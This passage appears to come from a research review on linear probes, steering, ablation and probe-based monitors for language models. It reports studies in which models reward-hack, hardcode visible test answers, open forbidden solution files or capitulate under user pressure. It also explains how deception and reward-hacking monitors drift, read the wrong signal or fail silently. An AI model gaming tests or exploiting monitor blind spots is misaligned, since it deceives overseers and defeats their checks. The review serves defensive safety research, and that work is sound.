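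The method also fails if the autoencoder discards the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tested it on another group's probe for Qwen3-8B, which detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the features that seemed to matter changed about a third of the probe's classifications on reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones.

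### Directions at right angles to each other

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports two probes that predict their targets equally well but have different effects when used for steering. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

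Yap wrote pairs of prompts to bring out more or less of five traits. One was eagerness to use tools. Another was risk calibration, which covered willingness to try new approaches, widen the task and tolerate uncertainty. Ridge probes on the features of one sparse autoencoder predicted these two traits with R² values of 0.792 and 0.795, respectively. Yap turned each probe into a steering vector by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its probe weight.

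At its chosen strength, the tool-use vector increased the number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, by 0.39 standard deviations. The risk vector made the agent ask fewer questions but did not lead it to do anything else instead. In the condition Yap reports, the agent used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Yap concludes that the risk direction is "causally inert", meaning it predicts cautious or bold behaviour but does not cause it.

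That conclusion is too strong. At a multiplier of 2, the risk vector increased the share of runs in which the agent asked the user nothing by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for the vector built to increase autonomy. The risk vector also had an effect of 0.40 on its own target measure, the share of tool calls that run code or write files. Disruption may explain much of this, because an agent that has stopped using tools also asks no questions. Steering with a random vector of the same size would have measured how much disruption to expect, but none of the 35 steered conditions used one.

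The contrast with the tool-use vector is also uncertain. With 50 scenarios per condition, an effect of 0.39 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so much of the effect could be due to chance. The experiment does show that the risk vector failed to steer the agent as intended, despite the probe's high R².

Yap also stresses that the two probes are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.017 between their weights on the features and −0.065 between the steering vectors. But this angle is between two probes, while the one in the calendar experiment was between a probe and a subspace whose removal destroyed the answers. Probes for two different traits will often be nearly perpendicular whether or not the model uses either direction. The angle is evidence that the risk probe does not simply measure tool-use eagerness, but it does not show that the risk direction is outside the mechanism that produces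 the agent's behaviour.

Perpendicular vectors can evidently have similar effects. Yap's five other vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.086, and all of them made the agent less likely to ask the user for help. Most of them come from different layers, though, which makes the angles between them harder to interpret.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides a clearer case at a single layer. It uses pairs of simulated physics videos, each with a question about the outcome that is answerable for only one video in the pair. In the unanswerable videos, either a wall hides the outcome (the occlusion set) or the video stops before an unpredictable process, such as a tumbling die, has finished (the chaotic set). A model should say it cannot answer the question for these videos.

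For each set, Pramono and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between unanswerable and answerable videos at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. The two directions had a cosine of −0.05. The researchers then added each direction while the model processed answerable videos, under a prompt that allowed it to answer "I don't know". The table shows how often it declined to answer.

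| Direction added | Answerable chaotic videos | Answerable occlusion videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0% |
| Chaotic | 70% | 2% |
| Occlusion | 90% | 46% |

Pushing along either direction makes the model decline on the kind of video that direction came from, although the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The comparison is rough, because each figure comes from 50 pairs, and Pramono and colleagues judged the two same-set results by keywords and the others with a panel of language models. A push of equal size along the chaotic direction had almost no effect on occlusion videos (2%), so not every push makes the model decline.

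The directions also affect refusals that occur without steering. When Pramono and colleagues subtracted the occlusion direction on unanswerable chaotic videos, the share of questions the model declined fell from 76% to zero. They conclude that the direction is enough to cause or suppress a refusal, but caution that it may represent a general tendency to hedge. They have not shown that ordinary refusals depend on it.

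A direction that transfers well for detection may transfer poorly for steering. Logistic regression probes trained on chaotic videos detected unanswerable occlusion videos with an AUROC of 0.882, while probes trained on occlusion videos scored 0.757 on chaotic ones. Steering transferred much better from occlusion to chaotic videos than the reverse. The probes used layer 9, which Pramono and colleagues chose for its score on the target data, so the comparison does not test the same directions for detection and steering. It still shows that steering results are a poor guide to how well a detector will generalise.

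### Whether better probes find directions that matter more

Yap's two probes had the same R² but different effects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, argue that a probe's quality can still predict its causal relevance. They studied capitulation, in which a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects.

They asked models trivia questions and followed each answer with several kinds of objection, such as a plain expression of doubt or an appeal to an expert. For questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they computed a direction as the difference between the two outcomes' mean activations just before the model's second reply. They scored each direction on held-out questions and counted it as usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and higher than that of directions fitted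 to shuffled labels.

None of the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer passed, while all three with 7 billion or more did. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in three models and measured how often each still gave in.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in capitulation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
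| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction in Qwen 7B lowered the capitulation rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. The model withdrew its answer without giving another about as often as before, so the drop was not simply due to evasion. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to capitulation, although most of the capitulation remained.

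The evidence that AUROC predicts the effect is much weaker. Even if AUROC were unrelated to the effect, a single working direction out of three would have the highest AUROC a third of the time. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may work just as well. The Llama result excludes an effect of that size, but 13% of that model's outputs degenerated into repetition, both with and without the ablation. Qwen 14B passed with an AUROC of 0.720 and would have provided a fourth test, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed its ablation because of the cost.

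It is also unclear what the direction represents. When a model gave in to one objection and held firm against another on the same question, the two objections were of different types, so a direction can partly separate the outcomes by the objections' wording. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this in the attention heads of the first layer, where the model has done almost none of the computation that determines whether it will give in. In Qwen 7B, 57% of those heads separated the outcomes better than their own shuffled baseline, compared with 25% in the middle layers. Removing a direction that partly encodes the type of objection could still reduce capitulation, because plain doubt made this model give in more often than emotional pressure did.

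A useful probe can also have a very small causal effect. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) studied LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. When they swapped letters in mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but the model's average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. A linear probe on the answer's activations was better than this confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

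Yadav and colleagues then pushed the activations along the probe's direction by −4 to 4 units, where one unit raises the probe's log-odds by one. Each unit towards "correct" lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer by 0.0016. Pushes of the same length in random directions raised it by less, so the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

The effect is also tiny. Across the full range of eight units, the probability of the answer fell by about 1.3%, and halving it would take more than 400 units if the trend continued. The fall was about the same for right and wrong answers. Steering did not measurably raise the probability of the correct answer, nor did it measurably change accuracy when the model generated its answers again. The accuracy test used only 100 problems, so it could have missed a change of several percentage points.

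Yadav and colleagues conclude that intervening on the direction changes the model's confidence but not its correctness. That fits the results, but the small effect does not show that the model makes little use of the signal the probe measures. They used the smallest push that changes the probe's score by the desired amount, which may leave the signal itself almost unchanged. In the earlier example of a perfect probe 85 degrees from the direction a model uses, the smallest push that raises the probe's score by one unit changes the output less than 1% as much as a real one-unit increase in the signal.

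Yap's steering vectors have the same limitation, because they also come from probe weights. Yap did not compare them with difference-of-means vectors, which follow the pattern in the activations more closely. That comparison might have shown whether the risk probe found nothing that matters to the agent's behaviour, or found a real signal but gave a poor direction for steering.

### What steering and ablation each show

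Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change behaviour, while ablation tests whether behaviour depends on what is already there. The two can disagree about the same direction. Suppose that, near a given activation h, the output changes in proportion to g · h. For a direction u of length one,

change from steering = α(g · u)

change from ablation = −(u · h)(g · u)

The effects of steering and ablation both depend on g · u, the output's sensitivity to the direction. The effect of ablation also depends on u · h, the amount of the direction already present in the activation. If the sensitivity is 0.5 and the activation's component along the direction is 0.2, ablation changes the output by 0.1, while steering with α = 10 changes it by 5. Steering along a direction may therefore have a large effect even if that direction hardly affects the model in normal use.

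Neither formula covers behaviour that depends on combinations of signals. Suppose a model declines to answer depending on two signals, A and B.

| Condition for declining | Remove A when both are present | Add A when both are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | The model still declines | The model starts to decline |
| Both signals are necessary | The model stops declining | The model still answers |

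In the first row, a researcher who only ablated A would wrongly conclude that it does not matter. This can happen when the model holds two copies of the same information, so fitting a new probe after an ablation is a useful check. In the second row, a researcher who only steered along A would make the same mistake.

Pramono and colleagues found a pattern similar to the second row in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the prompt did not mention declining, adding the directions raised the refusal rate on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%, averaged over eight combinations of direction and video set. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", adding them raised it from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the directions lowered the refusal rate on unanswerable videos from 10% to 4%, even under the first prompt. The model may need both a sign that evidence is missing and permission to decline. LLaVA-Video-7B did not show this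 restriction, so a failure to steer under one prompt may be specific to that prompt and model.

The effect of steering also depends on when the vector is added. Adding Yap's autonomy vector at every token increased the agent's tool use by 1.01 standard deviations. Adding it only while the model processed the prompt increased tool use by 0.61 standard deviations, and adding it only while the model generated its response had no measurable effect. A test limited to the response would have missed one of the strongest steering effects in the study.

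Even when steering fails at several strengths and in both directions, it may not have changed the property in question. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes unrealized gains and losses from realized ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take afterwards. A direction fitted to one set of prompts also separated the two cases in new prompts.

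Walsh and Barkett steered the model along the direction between "paper" and "settled" and asked how much it would bet next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 11.80 francs when they steered towards "paper" and by 7.24 francs when they steered equally far towards "settled". A real effect should have changed sign when the direction was reversed. They conclude that a representation can be readable without controlling behaviour.

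However, they also steered the model with a slightly different version of the direction while asking it to label each scenario "paper" or "settled". Steering towards "settled" raised the share of scenarios given that label only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it only to 12.0%. If steering barely changes the model's answer to a direct question about the property, it is a weak test of whether the property affects the model's bets. An error that repeated the instructions in some prompts makes this check less reliable, but most steering studies include no such check.

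Positive results also need controls, because either kind of intervention can simply disrupt the model, as some of Yap's vectors may have done. Tiwari and colleagues compared their feature sets with random features and confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False", but they did not compare removing the whole truth direction with removing a random direction that carries as much of the activation. Aamir and Bin Adil's negative control was a weak direction in a different, smaller model, so it cannot show what removing an unrelated direction would do in Qwen 7B.

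Swapping a direction's component between matched inputs, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth years, avoids some of these problems because it gives the component a naturally occurring value. The combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Pramono and colleagues suggest a similar test for their paired videos, which differ only in whether the question is answerable. If giving an unanswerable video the component from its answerable partner made the model answer, that would be better evidence that ordinary refusals depend on the direction than the effect of a large push either way.

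## When a monitor can rely on a correlate

Ablation, steering and swaps test whether a model's behaviour depends on a direction. A monitor can work even if the behaviour does not depend on the direction it reads, as long as its score rises when the model deceives someone and stays low when it doesn't. A smoke alarm is useful in the same way, although smoke does not cause fires and clearing it would not put one out.

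### What the score depends on

Let the deceptive state be whatever inside the model makes it assert something that it represents as false, in order to mislead. A probe may read that state directly:

```
deceptive state → answer
deceptive state → probe score
```

It may instead read a by-product, which is an effect of the state that the model does not use again:

```
deceptive state → answer
deceptive state → by-product → probe score
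```

Or it may read a cue in the prompt, such as an instruction to lie, that accompanied the state in the training data:

```
prompt cue → deceptive state → answer
prompt cue → probe score
```

Ablating the by-product leaves the answer unchanged because the by-product has no causal effect on it. Ablating the trace of the cue can also leave the answer unchanged, if the model has already formed the deceptive state by the layer where the trace is ablated. So if the answer does not change, an operator cannot tell which of the two the probe detects.

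The difference appears when the prompts change. Suppose a probe flags 95% of cases where the feature it detects is present and 1% of all others, and only 2% of the lies in real use follow an instruction to lie. A probe that detects the by-product of lying still catches 95% of the lies, while one that detects the instruction catches 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%.

| What the probe reads | Ablate it | Compare a lie with an honest answer to the same prompt | Add the cue but keep the answer honest |
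|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive state | Answer changes | Score differs | Score stays the same |
| By-product | Answer stays the same | Score differs | Score stays the same |
| Prompt cue | Answer stays the same | Score stays the same | Score rises |

Ablation tests whether the readout affects behaviour, but a monitor depends on whether the readout tracks the state. Fadnavis and colleagues base their warning about monitors on the ablation column. The other two columns contain better reasons to distrust current deception probes, since several probes flagged honest answers that contained a cue, or responded to an instruction that the model had not followed.

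Detecting a cause of deception is not enough either. Pressure to make a sale may cause many lies, but it is also present in plenty of honest conversations, so a probe for it would raise many false alarms.

Researchers can also study the link from state to readout by tracing which earlier parts of the model contribute to a probe's score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for a toxicity probe and finds that two features in the first layer carry most of the traceable signal. One responds to insults about someone's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Such a probe would probably miss a politely worded threat, even if it scored well on a test set full of slurs. A sentiment probe for film reviews was harder to trace, perhaps because a reviewer's opinion depends on whole sentences, including negations and metaphors. A similar trace for a deception probe could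 show whether its score comes mainly from the words of the system prompt.

### Why a by-product might drift

The case against relying on a by-product is that further training may not preserve it. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors. If later layers use a signal, an update that garbles it makes the model worse, and further training tends to repair the damage. Nothing in the model uses a by-product, so an update can shrink, reverse or remove it without making the model worse.

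Nothing in training ties a readout the model doesn't use to the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. Suppose a monitor reads a by-product equal to 0.8 times the deceptive state, and an update to the model changes the 0.8 to zero. The model's answers and benchmark scores stay the same, but the monitor stops flagging deception, as it would if the model had stopped lying. Only a test with labelled lies would reveal the change, and operators don't have those labels.

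Freezing the weights only partly answers this argument. It keeps the by-product from changing between updates, so an operator can retest the monitor after each one. But the frozen model may still receive prompts unlike any in its training, and training did nothing to make the by-product track the deceptive state on those prompts.

The argument is a weaker reason to prefer probes on directions the model uses, because the model's use of a signal protects the information but doesn't guarantee that an old probe can still detect it. Suppose one layer writes a signal along direction a, and a later layer reads it from a. If training moves both layers to another direction at the same time, the output doesn't change, but a probe fixed on a stops working.

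Some of the best evidence on how much drift occurs in practice comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026). In one experiment, they trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%, so the model was relying heavily on the background.

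They then added a penalty for letting a background direction in a middle layer influence the answer. Worst-case accuracy rose to between 85.9% and 93.8%, depending on the form of the penalty. The direction they had found before training still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A readout can therefore remain accurate after a model has largely stopped relying on the feature it detects. When they applied the penalty at the last layer instead, some versions preserved the readout and others destroyed it.

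Language models gave similar results. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of answers, mostly a preferred one from a strong model and a rejected one from a weak model. The training penalised the model's reliance on a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted probe still separated the cases perfectly. In another experiment, training Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers rotated the difference between the average harmful and average safe activations by about 50 degrees. The original harmfulness probe still scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 before training. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between patterns and filters implies that an old filter can still detect a property after the direction in which it appears has moved a long way.

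A monitor that was not a linear probe also kept working after further training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) fitted it to an early version of a coding model. Reinforcement learning then made the model much more prone to reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task). Qu reports that the unchanged monitor still detected and located the reward hacking.

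These results are evidence that drift doesn't quickly ruin every monitor. However, the background is visible in the picture, and harmfulness and sycophancy are largely visible in the text. Such features are useful for many tasks, so a model is likely to keep representing them. An intention to deceive may leave no trace in the text, so its by-products could be less stable.

To respond to drift, Fel and colleagues suggest testing the original probe first, then a refitted linear probe, a refitted nonlinear one, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text. If the original fails but the refitted linear probe works, the information is still there and the monitor needs recalibrating. But every step after the first requires new labelled examples, and so does finding out that the original probe has failed.

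### Probes in production

Google's monitors for Gemini are the best-documented case of probes in use. Kramár and colleagues chose among candidate probes by their error rates on labelled requests and did not factor in whether Gemini uses the directions those probes read.

Like the linear probe that averages over tokens, a plain attention probe failed on very long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and this one missed 87.88% of the attacks because it spreads its weights over the whole prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is nonlinear, because it first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes a weighted average within each sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute a short attack.

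The table compares it with the averaging linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test data | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
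| False alarms: harmless multi-turn security talk | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe matches or beats the language model on short attacks, long attacks and known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It does so at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does worse on multi-turn attacks, perhaps because only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were multi-turn. It also misses more than 40% of attacks that another model has rewritten as stories.

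An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe came close to that rate with training only on short prompts, so changing how a probe combines its scores can partly replace training data from the new conditions. Kramár and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide and that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

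These results show that a monitor chosen only for its error rates can be good enough to deploy. This was possible because security experts can read a request and say whether it asks for an attack, so Google could test whether the monitor's score tracked this on hundreds or thousands of attacks of each main type. No comparable collection of examples exists for a model's own deception.

Anthropic has also published work on probes for harmful content that a person can recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic set the threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, the probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as language models fine-tuned for the purpose. They did worse when they read fewer layers. The jailbreaks came from a fixed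 set, so the comparison does not measure how well the probes would resist attackers who adapt to them.

Probes take very little compute. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the model needs roughly 54 billion, about 140,000 times as many. Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

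### Passing uncertain cases to a larger classifier

A probe takes so little compute that an operator can run it on every request and reserve a slower classifier, such as a language model, for doubtful cases. This arrangement, called a cascade, uses two thresholds. The monitor passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest for the language model to decide.

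Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash. Sending more raised the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a cascade within the probe itself. Their classifier starts with an ordinary linear score and can add terms that depend on products of activation numbers:

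score = b + w · h + λ₁(u₁ · h)² + λ₂(u₂ · h)² + … + higher powers

Training fits the linear part first, freezes it, then fits the squared terms, and so on. This makes each shortened version, which keeps only the earlier terms, a working classifier. When the monitor runs, it stops adding terms as soon as its estimated probability of harm is far enough from one half.

Suppose the monitor stops after the linear score if the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A linear score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, so the monitor flags the request immediately. A score of 0.4 gives 0.60, so the monitor also computes the squared terms. If these add −3.0, the score falls to −2.6 and the probability to 0.07, so the monitor lets the request through.

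Oldfield and colleagues tested this on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and categories of harm, the extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. The cascade performed about as well as the full classifier while using little more computation on average than the linear probe alone.

Neither kind of cascade helps if the probe detects the wrong thing. If a probe has learned to detect an instruction to lie, a lie told without that instruction will probably score too low to reach the second classifier. An operator can check for this by also sending a random sample of low-scoring cases to the larger model, but the sample has to be large when lies are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a sample of 10,000 would contain one lie on average.

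### From requests to the model's own conduct

Most of these monitors detect properties of a request or a conversation. McKenzie and colleagues' 2025 monitor, which introduced the rule of taking the highest average over a sliding window, detects high-stakes interactions, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. According to Oldfield and colleagues, it also saved a great deal of computation by using a language model only when the probe's output was uncertain. But a situation can be high-stakes whether the model behaves well or badly, so an operator can use such a probe to decide where to look more closely, but not to determine what the model intends.

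Some monitors track something closer to the model's own behavior. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (presented at ICML 2026), Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues scored every token of a model's written reasoning to predict how the model would go on to behave. They tested four reasoning models on four datasets about safety and mathematics. Averaging the activations, or using only the last token, gave nearly random predictions, while taking the maximum gave an AUROC of up to 0.95. How the score changed over time, including its trend and volatility, separated the outcomes better than any single reading.

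This adds to the evidence from long prompts that a sound probe can fail because of how the monitor combines its scores. But the best way to combine them varies with the task. Tillman and Mossing got better results from the last token than from the largest value of each activation. The 0.95 is the best result, not the average, and a model's future behaviour can often be guessed from the question alone.

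Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for cheating by AI agents. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its researchers derived a direction that accompanied this behaviour from the difference between average activations on simple made-up coding examples. They report that their probes caught cases that monitors of the written reasoning missed, and worked well beyond their training data.

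Researchers looked for the internet text that most activated the direction to find out what it represents. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat. The direction evidently responds to the idea of gaming a measure, not only to a particular coding trick. A monitor that uses it may therefore raise false alarms when an agent reads or writes about cheating without doing it.

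A probe for conduct also has to detect something that the output does not already show. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, linear probes detected reward hacking almost perfectly on new examples but added almost nothing, because the hack consisted of copying a value from the prompt, which a simple text search could find. A correlate outside the model, such as a copied value or a record of which files an agent opened, is easier to verify than one in its activations.

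### Probe scores as a training signal

A developer can also use a probe during training, by reducing the reward for answers with high scores. Fel and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target. A file contains the exact target, but the instructions forbid opening it.

The model makes 32 attempts at each problem. The training procedure takes the highest probe score in each attempt and calculates how many standard deviations it is above or below the average for that problem. It then subtracts 0.4 times this number from the reward, or less when the rewards vary little. An attempt whose probe score is 1.5 standard deviations above average can therefore lose 0.6, compared with the reward of 1 that a correct first try earns.

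With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With the probe penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96 to 98% of problems without it. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that were not part of the training. The untrained model opened a forbidden file of solutions in 30% of puzzles, and the ordinarily trained model did so in 99%. With the probe penalty, the model opened it in at most 0.4% of puzzles, and the share it solved honestly rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%.

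The near-perfect score on arithmetic is weaker evidence than the improvement in chess, because the arithmetic target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could learn this pattern and succeed without opening the file. It is also unclear how much the probe was needed, because opening a file is a visible action. Fel and colleagues compared the probe with discarding the attempts that opened the file, and discarding worked in only one run out of three. But discarding an attempt does not punish it, and they did not test a direct penalty for opening the file. That test would have shown what the probe contributed.

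Some of the penalties used a direction derived from synthetic software tasks unrelated to this game, and they also worked, which suggests that the probe's signal is fairly general. A probe can thus guide training as long as its scores rank bad attempts above good ones, even if no one has shown that the model relies on its direction.

The probe could remain useful as a monitor despite the penalty. When the probe only affected the reward, its balanced accuracy at detecting forbidden file access fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, and a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98. In these tests, the trained model read transcripts written by the original model, so the results do not show whether the probe would detect the rare violations that the trained model still commits. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project on reducing false statements, also found that a probe remained useful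 as a monitor after being used as a reward.

Training a model against a probe can lower the probe's score without removing the behaviour it is meant to detect. A low score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, and the developer has to check for the behaviour by other means.

Training a model for low scores can also make it less useful. In experiments on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues used a harmfulness direction as the reward and reduced a standard measure of harmful answers from about 0.70 to 0.01. But the share of safe questions that the models answered also fell, from 98% to between 80% and 86%. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness. The models in the study have at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would work as well on the largest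 systems.

### A score that stayed near zero

A low score can also mean the monitor is not working. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes a probe whose score stayed at about 10⁻⁹ while the model cheated on about 96% of its answers.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write short programs. For each program, the model could see one test and was rewarded for passing it, while other tests stayed hidden. The model could cheat by writing a program that returned the visible test's expected answer without solving the problem.

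Zhou and Tao fitted a linear probe to layer 29 of the model and checked it on 256 earlier answers, half of them hacks. Its AUROC of 0.775 met the standard they had set. They then subtracted the probe's estimated probability of cheating from the reward and also trained the model to lower that probability directly.

In the check, the probe read the activation at the end of the program. During training, the software added a short exchange in which someone asks whether the response was truthful and the model says yes. The probe read the last token of that exchange, where its output was about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step to the last. All three training runs ended with the model cheating on 95 to 97% of problems, compared with 98% in a run without any monitor.

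The probe had no effect because its raw score was so low that even a large increase would barely have changed the probability. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a raw score of about −20.7. If cheating had raised that score by 5, a large change for most probes, the probability would still have been only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The reward also included a small penalty for long programs, with a coefficient of 0.003, and the penalty for cheating was negligible by comparison. The training signal that directly lowers the probability is also almost zero, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at such low scores.

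Zhou and Tao attribute the failure to the change of position. In terms of the causal diagrams, the link from the state to the score was missing at the position the monitor read, whatever the probe had detected at the end of the program. The score was already near zero at the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model much, so this is not a case of a model learning to evade a probe. The result also does not show that a probe must read a cause of behaviour, because, as Zhou and Tao say, their experiment does not test a probe with a usable range of scores.

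The same study contains a warning that does not depend on this fault. Two other monitors, which do not read activations, estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. Their median score at the end of training was zero in all six runs. Only the hidden tests showed that the model cheated on 9 to 16% of problems in three of those runs and on 88 to 94% in the other three.

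An operator can detect a broken monitor before relying on it by running known good and bad cases through the same software that will be used in deployment, with the same added text, token position, layer and threshold. If the scores barely differ, the absence of an alert carries no information. Repeating the check after every change to the model or software would also catch some kinds of drift. Bad cases are easy to collect for attack requests and hard-coded programs, but for deception the operator would have to use instructed lies or models trained to lie as substitutes.
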